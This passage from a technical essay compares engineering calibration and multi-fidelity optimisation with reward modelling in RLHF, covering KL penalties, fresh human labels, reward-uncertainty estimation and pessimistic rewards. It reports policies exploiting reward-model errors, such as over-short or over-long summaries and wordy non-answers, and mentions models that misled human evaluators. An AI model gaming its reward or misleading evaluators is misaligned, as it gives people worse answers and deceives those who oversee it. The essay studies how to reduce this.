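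Madhavan, Hart and van Bloemen Waanders (2026) do this for designs with very many variables in *Hyper-Differential Sensitivity Analysis with Respect to Model Discrepancy*. They first optimise on a low-fidelity simulator that takes little computation. Then they run a high-fidelity simulator, which takes much more, at a few chosen designs. They fit the discrepancy between the two as a linear function of the design variables and calculate how it shifts the optimum. They choose each new run to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the discrepancy. In tests on chemical diffusion and fluid flow, a few high-fidelity runs improved the solution significantly.

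As in calibration, the data cannot determine the discrepancy without a prior. *Hyper-differential sensitivity analysis with respect to model discrepancy* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, warns that with so few runs, the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends heavily on which prior the engineer chooses.

Another approach confines the optimiser to a limited area, called a trust region, until the result is checked. In *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (2025), the algorithm optimises a fast approximate model inside the region and tests the proposed design. If the design passes, it becomes the centre of the next region, and the algorithm updates the approximate model. If it fails, the algorithm shrinks the region and tries again. In *BISTRO* (2025), the region can also grow when the approximate model proves informative. *MF-SCBO*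 (2026) runs the most accurate simulator on any design with an unreliable prediction before that design can become a centre.

A KL penalty resembles a trust region that never moves. It keeps the policy near the reference policy throughout training, whether or not the reward model is accurate there, and it involves no check of the reward model against a more accurate measure.

### Whether fresh human labels play the same role

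Developers can add such a check by collecting new comparisons during training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that developers train the first reward model on answers from the initial policy, which seldom score highly, so the model becomes unreliable at the high scores the policy reaches later. In iterated training, people label answers from the updated policy, and developers refit the reward model before training the policy again.

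The policy's answers are a good place to look for errors in the learned reward, because optimisation makes overrated answers more common. In the example with three answers, a sample of 100 answers from the reference policy contains about two of the worst kind. A sample of the same size from the policy optimised at τ = 0.1 contains about nine, and their low ratings would soon correct the reward. Rare errors are harder to find this way, because a policy that exploits an enormous error once in 100,000 answers would probably pass a check of a few thousand.

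Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels between rounds. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with new labels after each, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. The estimate implies diminishing returns, since going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea with a simulated gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

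Collecting fresh labels is more expensive than running a simulator a few more times. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), collecting human feedback in real time is too expensive when training samples so many answers. Each comparison also provides very little information. If people prefer the new policy's answers 52 per cent of the time, it takes about 2,500 comparisons for the two-point lead over 50 per cent to reach twice its standard error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows why comparisons near the current policy can reduce the error, but gives no rule for how many to collect.

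The main difference is that new data from a high-fidelity simulator can correct for physics that the low-fidelity one omits, while new labels from the same kind of raters contain the same biases as the old ones. The new labels help the reward model emulate the raters more accurately in the region the policy has reached, but they cannot correct the raters' own mistakes, such as those of the evaluators whom Wen and colleagues' models misled.

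Labels can act like high-fidelity runs only if they come from people or tools that judge answers more accurately than the original raters did. A developer could run a program's full set of tests instead of the two simplest, or give a doctor an hour to check an answer that a rater judged in three minutes. Such labels will always be scarce. Applying the engineers' methods would probably mean using them for answers from the current policy, particularly those that score far higher than anything in the original comparisons. There may be no better-informed judge for questions of taste or disputed values, in which case a developer can only limit how far the policy moves.

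## Uncertainty in a few parameters and uncertainty in a neural reward model

A developer could limit the policy mainly where the reward model is likely to be wrong, instead of limiting it everywhere. This requires an estimate of how uncertain each score is. Bayesian calibration provides one automatically, because its result is a posterior distribution over the parameters. A neural reward model also has a posterior, but nobody can compute it exactly, and the usual approximations omit the kind of error that a discrepancy term represents.

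### From eleven parameters to millions of weights

Collins and colleagues calibrate a model of how tin behaves under extreme pressure. It has 11 unknown parameters, including the yield strength of each of the metal's two phases. Each parameter has a physical meaning, so an expert can say in advance which values are plausible. After calibration, the analyst can plot each parameter's posterior and compare it with other experiments. To check the sampling algorithm, the analyst can run it from several starting points and see whether the results agree.

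These checks don't work for the weights of a neural network. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. In a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the units in each layer can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and every ordering gives the same reward function. Two sampling runs can therefore end at very different weights that represent the same function, so an analyst has to compare the networks' predictions instead.

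A prior on the weights has no plain meaning either. The prior for the friction machine encoded the belief that losses grow with effort. A typical prior for a network treats the weights as independent normal variables with mean zero, and nobody can tell from this how strongly the reward is likely to favour long answers. Collins and colleagues leave neural networks out of their review of Bayesian emulators, partly because the networks' uncertainty estimates are often less reliable than those of Gaussian processes.

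### Why uncertainty is stated over differences in reward

Comparisons leave the level of a reward arbitrary, so one reward model might score the two answers about South Africa's president 2.0 and 0.5, and another 102 and 100.5. The first answer's scores then have a standard deviation of 71, but both models score it exactly 1.5 higher than the second answer. The useful uncertainty is therefore about the difference between the two answers' scores.

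Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with the arbitrary level by adding a small penalty to the training loss:

η [ r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) ]²

where η is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, so both models would give about 0.75 and −0.75. Without this step, a developer who takes the lowest of several models' scores may just be selecting the model with the lowest arbitrary level.

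The same problem affects how we interpret disagreement between models. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may only reflect that some models give higher scores overall than others.

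### Approximating the posterior

The most common method is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained with different random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The mean of their predictions is the estimate, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty. If five models predict a reward gap of 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1, the estimate is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.47.

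Ensemble members trained on identical data disagree only where the data and the training procedure allow different fits. If a simple linear reward has a single best fit, every member will reach it, and the ensemble will show no uncertainty even with only a dozen comparisons. Some developers therefore train each member on a different random resample of the comparisons.

To save computation, the ensemble members can share one pretrained language model and differ only in the head, a small network that turns the model's features into a reward. A penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting point, which preserves the members' differences where the data provide little information. Alternatively, each member can have its own low-rank adapter, which leaves a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536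 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The Laplace approximation needs only one model. It finds the best-fitting weights, then approximates the posterior around them with a normal distribution. The faster the fit worsens as the weights change, the narrower the distribution. Suppose 69 of 100 raters choose the Ramaphosa answer. The best-fitting reward gap is 0.80, and the curvature of the log-likelihood there is 100 × 0.69 × 0.31 = 21.4. The standard deviation of the approximate posterior is therefore 1/√21.4, or 0.22.

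For a reward that is a weighted sum of features z, the curvature is a matrix:

H = Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

Here p is the predicted probability of the observed choice, λ comes from a normal prior on the weights, and I is the identity matrix. The variance of the gap between answers A and B is

(z_A − z_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z_A − z_B)

A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as whether the prompt concerns medicine, is the same for both answers in a pair, so the comparisons provide no information about its weight. More comparisons would not reduce the uncertainty in that weight, which contributes to the variance of a single answer's reward but not to the variance of the difference between the two answers' rewards.

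Developers can also apply the Laplace approximation to a low-rank adapter. They train the adapter, then calculate how much a small change in each adapter weight changes each answer's reward. These sensitivities replace the features z in the two formulas. For the rank-8 adapter above, H would have 4.3 billion entries, so it needs a further approximation, such as a product of smaller matrices. The result still describes the posterior around only one setting of the weights.

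Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time. It scores the same answer several times with different units switched off and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. But the dropout rate can determine that spread. For example, a reward might have one feature with a weight of 1.5. If dropout removes the feature 10 per cent of the time and otherwise scales it up to keep the mean unchanged, the standard deviation is 0.5, whether the weight was learned from ten comparisons or ten thousand.

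Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the posterior to a few directions in the space of weights. They first train a network on a small set of comparisons and record its weights along the way. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in which the weights moved. With θ* for the final weights and A for a matrix of these directions, they write every network as

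θ = Az + θ*

where z usually has 200 entries. Their networks have two hidden layers of 64 units. A covariance matrix for just the 4,096 connections between those layers would have almost 17 million entries, while the matrix for z has 40,000.

An extended Kalman filter then updates a normal distribution over z after each comparison and discards the comparison. To compute the update, it approximates the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate. Suppose z is a single number equal to the reward gap, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is set to 0.25. The predicted preference is 0.5 and the slope of the curve at that point is 0.25, so the update gain is 0.25/(0.25² + 0.25) = 0.8. If the rater chooses the first option, the mean rises by 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, and the variance falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8.

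On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, the filter predicted preferences at least as well overall as ensembles, dropout, a Laplace approximation and sampling of the last layer's weights. It trained about five times as fast as an ensemble. With labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to the people's differing preferences. They also say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

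### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods of estimating reward uncertainty for language models: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, Monte Carlo dropout in a model trained by direct preference optimisation, and a Laplace approximation for a linear reward. To save computation, the Laplace method omits the factor p(1 − p) from H. In the example with 100 raters, this would reduce the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.10, although the intervals also have an adjustable scaling factor.

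The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons, and repeated the training on datasets of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They started from either general Qwen 3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork reward models, which other developers had built from Qwen 3 using around 26 million preference pairs. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a standard collection of labelled comparisons.

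One measure was probability calibration. Another was a ranking score based on whether the model was confident, meaning that its intervals for the two answers' rewards didn't overlap. With w for the model's accuracy, and C⁺ and C⁻ for the shares of comparisons where it was confident and right or confident and wrong, the score is

C⁺ / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − C⁻ / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

A model that is always confident and right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.40. One that is confident and right in 50 per cent of cases, and confident and wrong in 5 per cent, scores 0.46. A model that is never confident scores zero.

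No method was best in every setting, and the base model mattered more than the choice of method. The ensemble of heads and the Laplace approximation, which both keep the language model's features fixed, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general model, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout. The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. In the two models examined for calibration, predicted and observed preferences differed by less than 10 percentage points on average under every method.

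These results help a developer choose a starting model, but the intervals based on fixed features do not include uncertainty about the features. The researchers chose not to train language models on the rewards, so the comparison does not show which method best prevents overoptimisation.

### Uncertainty within the assumed choice model

All these methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and should shrink with more data. *RewardUQ* distinguishes it from aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains in each choice even when the reward is known. The paper assumes that a fixed reward produces every choice through the Bradley–Terry formula. Both kinds of uncertainty are defined under this assumption, so neither measures how wrong the formula is.

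In the earlier Ramaphosa example, the answer's true advantage was 1.5, but the raters' bias reduced the log-odds to 0.8. With 100 comparisons, the Laplace approximation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.38 to 1.22, which already excludes the true value. With 10,000, the interval narrows to between 0.76 and 0.84. More comparisons give a more precise estimate of how raters choose, but they also narrow the interval around the wrong reward, as happened with the friction machine's efficiency when the analyst left out δ.

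Zhou and Biyik could not have found this problem in their main experiments, because they generated the labels from known rewards using the Bradley–Terry formula, which guaranteed that the choice model was correct. The experiments are still a fair test of how well a method handles limited data.

### When ensemble members share an error

Eisenstein and colleagues provide early evidence of the strengths and limits of ensembles. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed. From each language model they trained five reward models for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. At the largest size, the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

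The reward models disagreed much more about which answers to select. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including about answers that the other models scored lower.

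Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining therefore did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and both did better than a single reward model. But the language models still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. Their summaries were too short when they were trained for factual consistency and too long when they were trained for quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every reward model in the ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question.

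These results do not show whether the shared errors came from the raters, the choice of comparisons or the similar networks, but the effect on the ensemble is the same in each case. If each member's error is a shared part of 0.7 plus an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 25 members reduces that standard deviation to 0.1 but leaves the 0.7 unchanged. The members' disagreement measures only the independent part. Different pretraining makes the networks more varied but cannot remove the raters' bias towards long answers.

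### A calibrated judge can still bias the reward

Good probability calibration doesn't rule out a biased reward either, even if we define people's choices as correct. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, examine this for language models that judge answers in place of people. Suppose a judge compares accurate answers with inaccurate ones, and the two kinds of comparison below are equally common:

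| The accurate answer is | Judge's probability of choosing it | People who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 70% | 60% |
| Shorter | 70% | 80% |

Overall, people choose the accurate answer in 70 per cent of the comparisons where the judge gives it a probability of 70 per cent, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. But a reward fitted to the judge's probabilities gives length no weight, while one fitted to people's choices penalises the longer answer by 0.49. If two answers are equally accurate, people would choose the longer one 38 per cent of the time, but the reward fitted to the judge's probabilities predicts 50 per cent.

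A judge is calibrated if its errors average zero among comparisons with the same predicted probability. For the reward to be unbiased, the errors must also be unrelated to the features of the answers. Here the errors are +10 or −10 percentage points depending on length, so they cancel on average but still bias the reward.

Developers often ask for labels on the comparisons that seem most informative, and this selection can also remove the balance that made the judge calibrated. If the accurate answer is longer in most of these pairs, the judge will overstate people's preference for accuracy by nearly 10 points on average.

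Du and colleagues' remedy closely resembles Kennedy and O'Hagan's model. They set the judge's log-odds equal to the reward gap plus a discrepancy, which is a weighted sum of features learned from earlier disagreements between people and the judge. They model a smaller set of human labels without the discrepancy, which helps separate the reward from the judge's bias.

With one weight for the reward and one for the discrepancy, the information that the judge's labels provide about the reward is

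A − C²/D

where A and D are the information about each weight if the other were known, and C measures how similarly the two affect the labels. If A and D are both 1 and C is 0.8, only 0.36 remains. If C is 1, nothing remains, and only human labels can determine the reward. The selection method favours comparisons that remain informative after this subtraction and matter most to the policy.

Du and colleagues tested the method on archived Chatbot Arena votes with 17 judges. It reduced the loss from choosing a worse policy by 29 per cent compared with a version that used the same final estimate but ignored the overlap when selecting comparisons. Accuracy on new human choices hardly changed, at 58.27 versus 58.21 per cent. The advantage can reverse if there is too little earlier data to learn the judge's bias. The Arena test used a reward fitted to other human votes as the correct reward, so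 the method corrects a judge's differences from human voters but not the voters' own biases.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

Pessimism means giving the policy a lower reward where the reward model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one form from an imagined opponent. For each answer, the reward model gives a distribution p over possible rewards. The opponent replaces it with a distribution Q that makes the expected reward low, but pays for moving away from p. The answer's pessimistic reward is the smallest value of

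E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p)

For simplicity, they use the same τ as in the policy's own KL penalty. To find the minimum, define

Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/τ) / Z, with Z = E_p[ exp(−r/τ) ]

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence turns the opponent's total into

τ · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − τ log Z

The first term is never negative and is zero when Q equals Q*, so the pessimistic reward is −τ log Z. If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then Z = exp(−μ/τ + σ²/2τ²), which gives

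pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2τ)

Suppose one answer has a mean reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has a mean of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With τ = 0.5, their pessimistic rewards are 1.0 and 1.46, so the less uncertain answer ranks higher. With a very large τ, the pessimistic reward approaches the mean, and the more uncertain answer ranks higher. For an ensemble, the general formula −τ log Z approaches the lowest score among its members as τ goes to zero.

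The normal formula can give too low a score when τ is small. If eight ensemble members score an answer 2 and two score it −1, the general formula gives −0.68 at τ = 0.2, while the normal formula gives −2.6, which is below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because a few members are not enough to estimate the distribution's shape well. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent with five members.

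Someone who trusted the distribution and cared only about the average outcome would use μ, so probability theory alone does not require pessimism. People apply the penalty because they want to avoid bad results or distrust the distribution.

Pessimism helps most when answers differ in uncertainty and the reported uncertainty is high where the errors are large. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three answers where the estimate for the worst one was very noisy. A policy that ignored the noise did worse than choosing at random in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 0.15 per cent for one that allowed for it. They also prove that, if errors are independent, average zero and have known variances, the cautious policy is never more likely to do worse than the starting policy than one that ignores uncertainty. They acknowledge that ignoring uncertainty may bring higher rewards when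 the estimates are accurate.

Ensembles can meet the first two conditions when the policy produces unfamiliar answers that the members score differently. Pessimism can then reduce overoptimisation. But if the scores of all answers are equally uncertain, pessimism subtracts the same amount from each and doesn't change their ranking.

Shared bias can even make pessimism harmful. Suppose raters often saw long answers and overrated them. A long answer might then have a mean predicted reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, although its true reward is 0.3. An unfamiliar short answer has a correct mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With τ = 0.5, pessimism gives the long answer 0.99 and the short one 0.85, reversing a correct ranking.

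### High-dimensional problems in calibration

Engineers also work with problems that are too large to handle directly. In the tin example, Collins and colleagues ran the simulator at 5,499 parameter settings and recorded each resulting curve of velocity over time at 300 points. To emulate such output, analysts usually write each curve as an average curve plus a weighted sum of a few basic shapes, then fit a separate emulator to each weight.

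The emulators may predict the weights badly, and the retained shapes may be unable to reproduce the full curve. Better emulators reduce only the first error, so analysts measure the second on the simulator runs they already have and add it to the prediction's uncertainty.

Developers could do the same for a reward model restricted to a subspace, since the formula θ = Az + θ* assigns no uncertainty to directions outside that subspace. They could compare the restricted model's reward gaps with those of a fully trained network on new pairs, and add the typical difference to the intervals. This would account for the restricted model's limitations, but not for biases that both models learned from the raters.

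Calibration can also include a separate term for a known type of error. For example, a simulated wave may have the right shape but arrive late. Collins and colleagues describe a method that first stretches or compresses the time axis to align the simulated wave with the measured one, then calibrates both the aligned curves and the amount of stretching, so the discrepancy doesn't have to account for the delay. The judge's discrepancy in the model of Du and colleagues has a similar purpose, but they have to learn its features from human labels.

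Statisticians' uncertainty estimates are not always reliable either. Collins and colleagues tested several emulators on simulated data with 12 inputs and 15 outputs. All except a simple linear baseline produced 95 per cent prediction regions that contained fewer than 95 per cent of new outputs. The emulators treated the simulator as correct, so the test did not cover discrepancy between simulator and reality.

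In the tin example, the output is high-dimensional, but there are still just 11 physical parameters to infer. In other problems the unknown is a whole function, such as how easily water flows through the rock at each point of an underground reservoir. A prior can then encode the assumption that nearby rock tends to be similar, and an engineer can test the estimate at one point by drilling a well.
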